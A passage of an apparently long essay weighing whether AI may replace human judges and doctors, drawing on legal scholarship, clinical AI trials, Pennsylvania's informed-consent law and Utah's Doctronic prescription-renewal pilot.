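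Another difficulty is that nobody is entitled to mercy, which is why the law professor Aziz Huq argues against basing a right on it. A defender of the right can answer that people may be entitled to be considered for something without being entitled to get it. The two hundred people who entered the story prize all had a right to have the novelist read their stories, though none had a right to win. A defendant could likewise claim a hearing before somebody capable of mercy.

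### From the value of a process to a right

John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, defends a right to a human decision in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He starts from the idea that people have reason to care about how others reach a decision as well as about its result. The equal-accuracy test is designed to isolate this idea. Most people, for example, would object to a court that convicted only guilty people but never heard them.

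Getting from there to a right takes at least two more steps. The first is to show that a human judge is part of what makes the process valuable. A hearing alone is not enough, because a program could hold one, so Tasioulas's position needs something like Susienka's recognition or Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's equality. The second is to show that the defendant's interest in having a human judge is strong enough to put the state under a duty. If it is, the state cannot withdraw human judges merely because a program is somewhat cheaper, as it could if defendants only preferred a human judge.

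*The right to human decision*, a study of proposals for such a right, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed it. The proposals generally call for a person with final authority to review important decisions made by an algorithm, including judicial rulings. This is weaker than what Tasioulas and Susienka have in mind, because a reviewer who finds no mistake in the program's sentence may never have asked what the defendant deserves. It is also weaker than the rules in Italy and elsewhere that reserve the ruling itself to a judge.

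The best-known legal version, Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the reasons people give for this right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts" and that the law should find other ways to support human agency besides putting a person in the loop. A defender of the right could accept that Article 22 has failed but blame the word "solely", which is also the weak point of India's draft rules for judges.

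### Huq's case against the right

Susienka mistakenly cites Huq alongside Tasioulas as an advocate of a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four justifications for such a right and writes that "none of these yields a general justification". He tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also reads him this way.

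The first justification is accuracy. Huq argues that a program will often make fewer errors than a person doing the same task, and that letting people overrule it tends to make the results worse. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. He also points to the federal sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges no longer had to follow them, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. One study he cites found that drawing a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

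The second concerns the defendant's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq questions Susienka's assumption that a person shows more respect than a machine. Criminal courts often process people quickly, in public, and in front of a powerful stranger who may dislike them. Huq thinks many people would find a machine's indifference less humiliating. He suspects that the demand for a human may amount to "an aesthetic preference" about dealing with the state, and that the next generation may not share it.

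He also criticizes the arguments that machines fail to reason about individuals and that human decisions have wider benefits, such as letting the law develop. He accepts that some of these benefits are real but thinks they depend on how a country designs its institutions and don't give any particular defendant a right to be judged by a person.

Huq's evidence is strongest on prediction. An officer's forecast that someone will reoffend can turn out to be false, so researchers can count the errors. They can't count sentencing errors this way, because no later event shows whether six years was the right sentence. Huq notes that a difference between judges is not automatically a fault, and that saying when it is one requires a view of why we punish. But it is hard to believe that a defendant deserves six more months because of which courtroom he was sent to.

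His argument about humiliation shows that human judges can treat people badly, but not that a machine's indifference is a form of respect. A defendant may reasonably prefer being ignored to being insulted and still think he was owed better than either.

Huq is also more cautious about machine judges than his conclusion might suggest. He writes that machine decisions are "not presently appropriate for decisions with ethical or normative components", and that programs cannot take over many of the functions of trials. He would let a program predict reoffending for a sentencing judge, which is different from letting it choose the sentence. So in 2020 he and Susienka would have agreed about the clerk who reads out six years, but for different reasons. Huq's reason concerns what programs that find patterns in past data can do. Language models can now discuss at length what an offender deserves.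 If they come to do it well, his objection will weaken, but his arguments against a right to a human judge will be unaffected.

### Judging the opinion and ignoring its author

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who commented on *Phillips v. Parlade*, goes further. His *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) proposes a competition in which human judges and a program write opinions on the same cases. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?*, a panel of people would compare the results. If the program regularly won and were secure against hacking, Volokh would let it decide cases, whether or not any human judgment went into its opinions. It would be as reliable as a human judge and cost less.

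The argument for this is quite strong. Readers of a court's opinion cannot see into the judge's mind, so they can only ask whether the opinion deals fairly with the arguments and gives good reasons. If lawyers assess human judges this way, it seems arbitrary to apply another standard to a program. Volokh could reply to Susienka that a defendant never knows whether the judge bore the moral weight of the sentence, only what the judge said and did.

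Volokh's test suits appeals better than sentencing. An appeal court mainly produces reasons for other courts to follow, which are equally useful whoever wrote them, whereas a sentencing judge mainly decides on a number of years. A skilled writer could argue convincingly for giving Loomis either five years or seven, so a competition might identify the best writer without identifying the right sentence. People usually have to infer what a judge was thinking from outward signs, but they may still care about the thinking itself, just as people who entered the story prize could care about the novelist reading their work without seeing it happen.

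In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) offers another argument for AI judges. He imagines a country founded in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. People could ask it in advance whether something they planned to do was legal, a considerable advantage over a human judge. Kieffaber argues that anyone who believes judges should simply apply the text of the law must welcome such a system. But the law in *Loomis* set a maximum of seventeen and a half years and let Horne choose the sentence within it. He could not have arrived at six years by reading the text better. The legislature could replace that discretion with a fixed table of sentences, and a program could then apply the table without taking over anyone's judgment. The legislators would have done the judging before they had seen the defendant, much as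 the baseball officials decided in advance which strike zone the cameras would measure.

### What experiments on AI judges can measure

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, calls judging "an inherently human business". *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (Scottish Legal News, June 2026) reports his prediction that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine. Researchers can test that prediction, but no survey could settle his claim about what judging is.

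Some research supports him. The legal writer David Lat mentions a "human-AI fairness gap", meaning that people regard human judges as fairer than AI ones (Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*). The term comes from *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an article by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia that reports two experiments. Members of the public read short descriptions of legal proceedings and rated their fairness. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a person or an AI system, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge had reached the decision. Other things being equal, participants thought the human judge was fairer. Adding a hearing and a decision people could understand to the AI proceeding narrowed the gap, and some AI proceedings seemed no less fair than some human ones. Participants' preference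 for human judges was linked more to their belief that people decide accurately and thoroughly than to any specifically human quality.

That last finding counts against the claim that the public already believes in a right to recognition. Many participants seem to have held a capability claim, and might change their minds if AI judges proved more accurate. But they were reading about imaginary cases and had nothing at stake, and someone awaiting a prison sentence might answer differently.

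More importantly, a rating of fairness cannot show whether anyone has been wronged. If the novelist's secret never came out, the entrants would rate the story prize as fair. A court could exploit the experimental result by giving its program a warm voice and having it ask a few questions about the defendant's family. The ratings might well rise, although on Susienka's account nobody would have recognised the defendant. The experiments can help find out whether people would obey and trust an AI court. They also give some guidance on what a decent procedure should include, since people value hearings and reasons whoever the judge is.

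In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and in what precedent suggested. Precedent had a strong effect on the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but this did not work.

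Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could cite this as a sign that programs lack mercy, and Kieffaber could cite it as a sign that programs follow the law while judges follow their feelings. The experiment doesn't show which of them is right, because it measured what influenced each decision and not what should have. Sympathy for one side is arguably a fault in an appeal on a point of law, but a defendant's remorse or illness may be a good reason for a judge to reduce a sentence. The result is also weak evidence about newer models, or about a model that a court had trained to give weight to such facts.

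### A shorter sentence or a human judge

All the arguments for a human judge face the objection that a defendant may care much more about the sentence than about who or what imposes it. Suppose that Loomis could have chosen between Horne, who would give him six years in prison, and a program that would give him five. Only a defendant unusually devoted to recognition respect would choose Horne. Loomis had already put the outcome ahead of the process when he gave up his right to a trial in a deal that removed the most serious charges. Most convicted American defendants do something similar.

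The equal-accuracy test cannot answer this objection, because it holds the sentence constant. It can show that a defendant loses something when nobody judges the case, but not how much that loss matters compared with a year in prison. Susienka doesn't claim that recognition always comes first. She accepts that a society might decide to use AI in some of these cases. She also accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and that perhaps they should be allowed one.

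That concession seems right. If the court owes the defendant recognition, the defendant can presumably give it up. It would be strange to keep someone in prison for an extra year out of respect for them. The argument for a human judge then becomes an argument for offering defendants one and telling them honestly when no person has judged them.

Two considerations limit the case for letting defendants choose between a program and a human judge. First, pressure can make the choice less than free. If courts took a year off the sentence of anyone who accepted the program, nearly everyone would accept it, and human judges would be left for defendants who could bear the risk. Plea bargaining already works in much this way, and its critics say that it pushes innocent people into pleading guilty. Second, some of the benefits of human judging go to people other than the defendant. If Brennan-Marquez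 and Henderson are right that citizens should judge one another as equals, or if Susienka is right that judging keeps a society thinking about its punishments, then the public also has a stake in the choice. But each member of the public benefits only a little, while the defendant serves the whole extra year. These benefits might justify the expense of keeping human judges, but they are a poor reason for longer sentences.

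The objection is even stronger for a defendant who wants a fairer sentence. Someone from a group that judges have long treated harshly has little reason to expect recognition from them. A program that gives the same sentence for the same conduct may come closer to treating that person as an equal, at least if its designers have kept the old bias out. The disputed evidence on COMPAS shows that this condition may be hard to meet. An analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Florida, which the justices discussed in *Loomis*, found that the program was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white ones. Northpointe rejected the analysis.

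A court could use both a program and a judge to decide a sentence. The program would set a ceiling based on the sentences in similar cases, and the judge would hear the defendant and decide whether to go below it. The ceiling would protect defendants from an unusually harsh judge, and the judge could still recognise them as people and show mercy. Huq's warning about one-sided human review would apply, since judges might be most lenient towards people who remind them of themselves. The court would need to publish how often its judges went below the ceiling, and for whom.

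## Choosing a treatment and obtaining the patient's consent

A doctor normally needs a patient's agreement before treating them, whereas a judge can sentence a defendant who objects. The doctor and patient therefore both take part in the decision, and an argument for keeping it away from AI may apply to the doctor's part, the patient's part, or both.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, describes a 72-year-old patient with stage III lung cancer and two other illnesses, whose family disagrees about whether to try aggressive treatment or focus on comfort. The oncologist reads the same scans and laboratory results that an AI system could read.

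### What the scan leaves open

Whether the patient has cancer and how far it has spread are questions with right answers. The next stage, which doctors call management, is choosing tests, treatments and follow-up. For this patient, aggressive treatment offers a chance of living longer, but some of that time would be spent ill from the treatment. Palliative care offers more comfort but probably means less time. Someone has to choose which of these risks the patient should accept.

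Doctors who agree on a diagnosis can still have good reason to manage two patients differently. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, give the example of a two-centimetre lump found by chance in the upper part of a lung. The best plan might be an immediate biopsy for someone unlikely to come back, a later biopsy where the hospital can reliably arrange one, a scan for someone who dreads invasive procedures, or repeated imaging for someone who does not have long to live.

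The division between diagnosis and management is not perfectly clean. A doctor who decides to stop testing accepts some risk of a wrong diagnosis, and many management questions, such as whether two drugs interact dangerously, have right answers too. Even if a program could answer all of those questions better than any oncologist, this patient would still have a choice to make.

### Owning the risk

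UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports an October commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* by two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But clinical trials and guidelines reflect the patients studied, and real patients often have other illnesses or goals. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and somebody must answer for it. They conclude that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which they define as owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision.

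Most of this is a claim about accountability. If accountability were all that mattered, the oncologist could agree in advance to answer for whatever a program chose and sign its plans unread. Parsons and Rodman rule this out by adding that clinicians do not really own a decision unless they think it through themselves and have "a stake in its outcome". The requirement to think it through is close to step 3 of the argument from roles, that a person who merely passes on a system's answer has not judged the matter. Their account of genuine accountability therefore depends on a constitutive claim.

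The requirement to hold a stake is harder to classify. Parsons and Rodman write that being accountable for the result changes how a clinician compares the options, whereas a program has "nothing to lose", and that a clinician who expects to see the patient again will think about preserving the relationship. These are capability claims, because they concern how good the decision will be, and they could be false. A doctor who fears a complaint may order a scan the patient doesn't need, or continue a treatment because stopping it would be harder to defend. The patient also has a much larger stake than the doctor, so having a stake is a better reason for letting the patient decide than for letting the doctor decide.

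### Knowledge that arises in the conversation

Li makes the bolder claim that some of the oncologist's knowledge comes into being only in the encounter with the patient, and that trying to write it down as a rule destroys it. Li calls this "constitutive metis", from *metis*, a Greek word for practical knowledge of particular situations. For example, the oncologist may need to know what "quality of life" means to a patient who has never put it into words, or whether a daughter who insists on aggressive treatment is expressing the patient's wishes or her own grief. Programs can gradually acquire the other kind, "operational metis", which is familiarity with a particular system, such as knowing how a database tends to fail. Li compares the oncologist with a harbour pilot. The pilot's knowledge does not change the channels, but a doctor's reading of a patient can change what the patient thinks.

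This is a convincing account of why a plan based only on the patient's file may be wrong. It shows that someone or something has to talk to the patient, but not that a person has to. A patient could also discover what they want while talking to a program. Li answers that a program can't be sincere, because it has no inner life behind its words. Patients may well care about that, for much the same reasons Susienka gives for wanting a human judge. But that is a different argument, since an insincere listener can still learn what a patient wants.

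Li also holds that bearing personal responsibility for a diagnosis is "part of what makes it a judgment", so a diagnosis signed by a physician and an identical one produced by an algorithm are "not the same social act". The claim passes the equal-accuracy test, because the two diagnoses have the same content, and Li plainly intends it as constitutive. As stated, though, it seems wrong. A medical student who thinks a case through and recommends palliative care has made a judgment, even though nobody will hold the student responsible for the result. An oncologist who signs a program's plan without reading it is responsible for the plan but has not judged the case.

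Responsibility can help make a judgment count as the doctor's decision, and here Li relies largely on accountability. Li's clearest example is a routine tax return, which a computer could easily complete but somebody must sign under penalty of perjury. Li says this requirement reflects how societies allocate responsibility, and if so, a society could allocate it differently.

Li's objection to having doctors review finished plans is more useful. To tell whether a plan suits the patient, the oncologist would have to make the whole judgment again, after the system has presented the plan as complete. Li would have the oncologist lead and use AI for analysis and drafts, which is assistance rather than delegation.

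### When neither treatment is better

A further argument comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written for more than twenty years about hard choices. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, explains it with a choice between working as a musician and as an accountant. Applied to the patient with lung cancer, it runs as follows:

1. The patient understands both treatments, and neither seems better overall. One is better for time and the other for comfort.
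2. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one of them would make it the better choice.
3. Suppose a new drug slightly reduces the nausea that aggressive treatment causes. The patient may still not find aggressive treatment better than palliative care.
4. So the two were not equal. Chang says that such options are "on a par", meaning that we can compare them although neither is better than the other and they are not equal.
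5. If the options are on a par, there is no right answer for anybody to discover. The patient settles the matter by making a commitment, for example to put time with the family first, and the commitment gives the patient a reason that did not exist before.

Step 3 is the most doubtful, because it may show only that people cannot weigh time against comfort very precisely. One treatment might be better by a margin too small for the patient to notice, and a sufficiently good adviser might find it. This is hard to rule out, but it is also hard to see how the adviser could show the patient that the treatment was better.

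In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman uses parity to argue that there are theoretical limits on what AI can decide. Machine learning needs a function that scores outcomes, and scores can only be higher, lower or equal, so they cannot represent parity. Chang herself has proposed that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and "await human input", according to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025). That paper notes that Goodman wrote before ChatGPT and did not consider language models. A language model can tell a patient that neither treatment is better and ask what matters most to them, whatever scores its developers used in training. Goodman's limit therefore looks like a claim about what AI systems can do, and one that later systems have weakened.

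The part about commitment doesn't depend on any such limit. If there is no best treatment to discover, a program can still pick one, but the patient has not committed to it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* questions whether every hard choice needs a commitment, since some may allow a person just to pick. That is plausible for a choice between two holidays. A patient could also toss a coin between chemotherapy and palliative care, but most would probably want a reason they could live with when the side effects began.

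The patient must make the commitment, because it concerns how they will spend the time they have left. The argument from hard choices therefore counts against any doctor or program that decides for the patient. Kozlovski warns that people who hand such choices to AI become "marionettes", but a patient whose oncologist simply announces the treatment has no more control. Parsons and Rodman want doctors to work through hard choices with patients, which fits this argument well. Their talk of owning the risk is harder to reconcile with it if it means that the doctor chooses which risk the patient should run.

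*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends parity from a single chooser to several parties with different values. This patient and her family seem to have different values too, but as long as the patient is able to decide, the daughter's opinion should count only as much as the patient wants it to.

Before the patient can choose, the oncologist must still judge whether a 72-year-old with two other illnesses could survive the aggressive treatment, and should refuse to offer it if not. The patient may also ask what the oncologist would do and follow the advice. This can be the patient's own decision, because the patient has chosen to trust a particular person. By the same reasoning, a patient who understood what a program was could choose to trust it.

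### Trials of AI in management decisions

Parsons and Rodman were researchers on Goh's trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Ninety-two doctors worked through up to five written cases, and half of them, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's GPT-4. Experts had listed reasonable answers to each case and given each answer points. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points. Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case than those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so doctors who used it did no better than the model alone.

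In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) later gave the same five cases to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Its median score was 86%, compared with 34% for the doctors in Goh's trial who had worked without AI and 41% for those who had used GPT-4. In the version that *Science* published in 2026, the model's score is 89%.

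Those numbers exaggerate the difference in judgment. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the *Science* paper, mainly objects that the scoring rewards long lists. One question about a patient with weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary tests. Goh and colleagues had acknowledged that their scoring did not penalise wrong answers and might favour longer answers. Doctors often show good judgment by leaving things out, and this scoring gives no credit for that.

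In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) address this problem by penalising harmful recommendations as well as omissions. They took 100 cases from questions that general doctors had sent to specialists, and have since tested 101 American doctors on them. Doctors who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than doctors without AI, but still scored below the leading models working alone. The doctors with AI often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model. The models were far from safe. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

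In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wants to keep taking it. They present continuing cautiously, because of her wishes and the lack of alternatives, as a weaker answer than cancelling the next dose and sending her to an allergy specialist. The second answer is probably good advice, and a doctor may rightly refuse to give a drug on request. But anyone who writes a scoring guide, however careful, must decide in advance how much a patient's wish should count.

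Google's AMIE has come closer to the encounter that Li describes. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios. Actors playing patients had three text conversations with AMIE and three with a doctor, without knowing which was which. Specialists rated AMIE's treatments as appropriate in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the visit, and the doctors' treatments in 62% to 71%. The specialists and actors had no preference in about half the comparisons and usually preferred AMIE in the rest.

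AMIE's result weakens the claim that a program cannot manage the conversation. It is weaker evidence about hard choices, because the researchers built the scenarios around clinical guidelines, and Parsons and Rodman are concerned with patients whom the guidelines don't fit. An actor playing a patient is also not deciding how to spend their own last months, and so cannot make the commitment that Chang has in mind.

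The best evidence from real patients comes from a trial in Kenya that enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without AI advice. Reviewers found that officers with AI were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the estimate slightly favoured AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few failures in either group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

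The researchers reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious alert. Experts considered about 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in fewer than 20% of these cases. The experts thought the officers' response to the advice was unjustified in 72%.

Findings like these have encouraged some people to argue for removing the doctor. Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* reproduces the opening of an August 2026 *JAMA* article by a group including Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the investor Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors or doctors with AI, partly because doctors who rely on it may lose their skills. The head of the American Medical Association (AMA), John Whyte, replied that "physicians have to be in the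 loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them, but this is a weak objection if the model turns out to provide better treatment.

Sumant Ranji, a doctor who worked on the NOHARM study, gives a stronger reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He points out that much of the evidence for AI is about processes such as following guidelines, often with simulated patients. He adds that hospitals have learned from decades of quality improvement that better processes do not always make patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial as an example, but that trial tested people using AI, so it can't show how AI would have done alone.

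Emanuel and Khosla compare AI with doctors on five tasks: gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Programs may well take over much of this work, and renewing a routine prescription without a doctor raises few of the problems that this patient's case does. But even if Emanuel and Khosla are right, being better at all five tasks would not entitle a program, or a doctor, to decide whether the patient should value time over comfort.

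### A surgeon's duty to obtain consent in person

The law protects the patient's choice mainly through informed consent. Before certain procedures, a doctor must explain the risks and alternatives and obtain the patient's agreement. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court decided whether a surgeon could rely on staff for part of this duty.

Steven Toms, a neurosurgeon, operated on Megan Shinal to remove a brain tumour. She had to choose whether to have all of it removed. Leaving part of it would have been safer in the short term but would have made the tumour more likely to grow back. During the operation an artery was perforated, and Shinal suffered a stroke, brain injury and partial blindness. She had signed a consent form, but she and her husband sued, claiming that Toms had not obtained her informed consent. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider what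 Toms's "qualified staff" had told her, and they found for Toms.

The Supreme Court overturned that result by four votes to three. It held that a physician must personally inform the patient and personally obtain consent, as the law firm Lamb McErlane explains in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Decision Results in Sweeping Change to Informed Consent Law*. Justice David Wecht reasoned that without a direct exchange, the physician cannot be confident that the patient understands the risks and alternatives. Justice Max Baer dissented because he found no such requirement in the state's statute.

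According to the AMA's *Informed consent ruling may have far reaching negative impact*, Shinal had not claimed that Toms was negligent, and nobody argued that his staff had given her inaccurate information. The ruling comes close to passing the equal-accuracy test because the court held that accurate information from staff did not fulfill the surgeon's duty. Wecht's reason fits the test less well. If the conversation is meant to ensure that the patient understands, a nurse with more time may do it better than a surgeon, and so might a program.

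### What the 2021 reversal shows

The legislature reversed the ruling with Act 61, which the governor signed on 30 June 2021 and which allows a physician to delegate obtaining consent to a "qualified practitioner". *2021 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2021) lists physician assistants, nurse practitioners, midwives, certain registered nurses and other physicians. These practitioners must know about the patient's condition and the procedure, and work with the physician or under the physician's direction. The state Senate had passed the bill unanimously. Senator John Gordner complained that *Shinal* "severely hampers the concept of team-based care", according to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Senate approves bill allowing delegation of a doctors informed consent duties*.

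Stevens & Lee's *Back to 2017* explains that physicians in Pennsylvania could rely on their staff before 2017. So a talk with a well-informed nurse could satisfy the duty in 2016, could not in 2018, and could again after June 2021. The Act also applied to lawsuits that were still open, so a talk that was not enough when it took place could become enough later. Since nothing about patients or nurses had changed, this is strong evidence that the surgeon's personal duty came from a rule the state was free to rewrite, which supports the charge of circularity against the constitutive claim.

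The duty may have had value for patients despite the reversal. The legislators preferred a rule that suited medical teams, and they may have been right about most operations. But Shinal might reasonably have wanted to know how much risk Toms was prepared to take to remove the last of the tumour. A nurse could have told her what he intended, but only Toms could make that decision, and a question from Shinal might have made him reconsider.

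The legislature also kept part of the original rule. A patient may still ask the physician to answer a question or obtain consent, and the physician must then do so. This seems better than the rule in *Shinal* because it lets patients talk with the surgeon in person without requiring it of those who would rather talk to a nurse. It also lets the patient decide whether the physician's involvement matters, and the argument from hard choices supports leaving that decision to the patient.

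The legislature changed who may ask for consent, but the consent must still come from the patient or an authorised representative. The representative is an exception to the idea that only the patient can decide. If the 72-year-old became too ill to choose, the daughter might have to do it. She could not make the patient's commitment for them. She could only try to work out what the patient would have wanted, and a program with detailed information about the patient might help her do that.

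A patient who is left out of the decision may still have no remedy. Under the Act, as before it, a patient suing over missing information must prove that the information would have been a substantial factor in deciding whether to have the procedure. Someone who would have agreed anyway cannot win on that ground. Every patient must be informed, but the law compensates only those for whom the information might have mattered, so it treats consent partly as a protection against wrong choices.

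The Act covers chemotherapy and radiation, so it would apply to Li's patient in Pennsylvania. Its list of qualified practitioners includes only human professionals, although legislators in 2021 were thinking about nurses and had little reason to consider chatbots. A program could presumably explain the treatments over several evenings, as a leaflet or video might, and answer questions that the patient was embarrassed to ask the oncologist. A physician or another listed practitioner would still have to obtain the consent. The patient could insist that the oncologist do it, but would need to know about this option, and the Act does not require anyone to mention it.

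## Prescription renewals and eye diagnoses made without a doctor

Pennsylvania let surgeons delegate the consent conversation to nurses and other trained people. Utah is now testing whether software can take over prescription renewals from licensed clinicians. On 6 January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a video consultation service. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals. If patients are no worse off, defenders of the constitutive claim, that deciding is the work of the role, will have to explain why it never covered renewals.

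### From request to pharmacy

The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
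3. The software looks for the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer one with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise a doctor decides.
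6. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system, and may refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The software can renew about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not cover every drug that calls for laboratory tests. The approved list includes certain blood thinners, and in the same memo the policy office asked for current laboratory results before patients could keep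 renewing them.

For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be a much lighter check than the agreement requires.

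### The waiver and the named prescriber

Practicing medicine without a license is normally unlawful in Utah. In 2024 the legislature created the policy office and allowed it to suspend particular rules so that companies could test AI products. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce the licensing law against Doctronic over these renewals, as long as the company follows the terms. The agreement lasts 12 months from signature and allows one extension of up to 12 more months, so on a literal reading the pilot needed an extension to continue past October 2026.

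Utah's arrangement differs from the Australian deeming laws. The state has allowed Doctronic to authorise renewals and promised not to punish it for doing so, but has not declared that the software's answer counts as a doctor's.

The waiver also protects doctors. The division will not discipline a Doctronic doctor for relying on the software "solely by being the named prescriber", provided that the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, then, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who had never considered it. The state has agreed in advance that this doctor may decide in name only. Utah could therefore be an example of software taking over a doctor's act, but it could equally be an example of doctors still formally prescribing while giving up the judgment, which step 4 of the argument from roles calls a lapse.

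Liability is less settled than the waiver. The agreement preserves all of an injured patient's legal remedies against Doctronic, and the company must cover any claims against the state offices involved. But Doctronic asserted in its public terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the policy office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was functionally "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. According to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, thinks it is unclear whether the company will bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally does, because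 the issue has hardly come before the courts.

*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page about the pilot, calls renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics" when explaining why software may do them. But the office treats a renewal as clinical judgment when explaining why the company should be liable, which makes renewals harder to dismiss as paperwork.

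### Results and changes since January

The published results come from reviews by Doctronic's own doctors, although the state released them and has started an independent evaluation. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

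A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and usually thought them appropriate. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors supported the software in 97% of its recommendations. That figure overstates the doctors' support for the software if, as it appears, second doctors saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, because they might have objected to some that the first approved.

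Even 97% would be too low for a second renewal pilot in Utah, with the company Legion Health. Doctors must agree with the software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests before that pilot can move to its next phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's agreement also uses how often doctors agree with the software as a benchmark, but it sets no minimum.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

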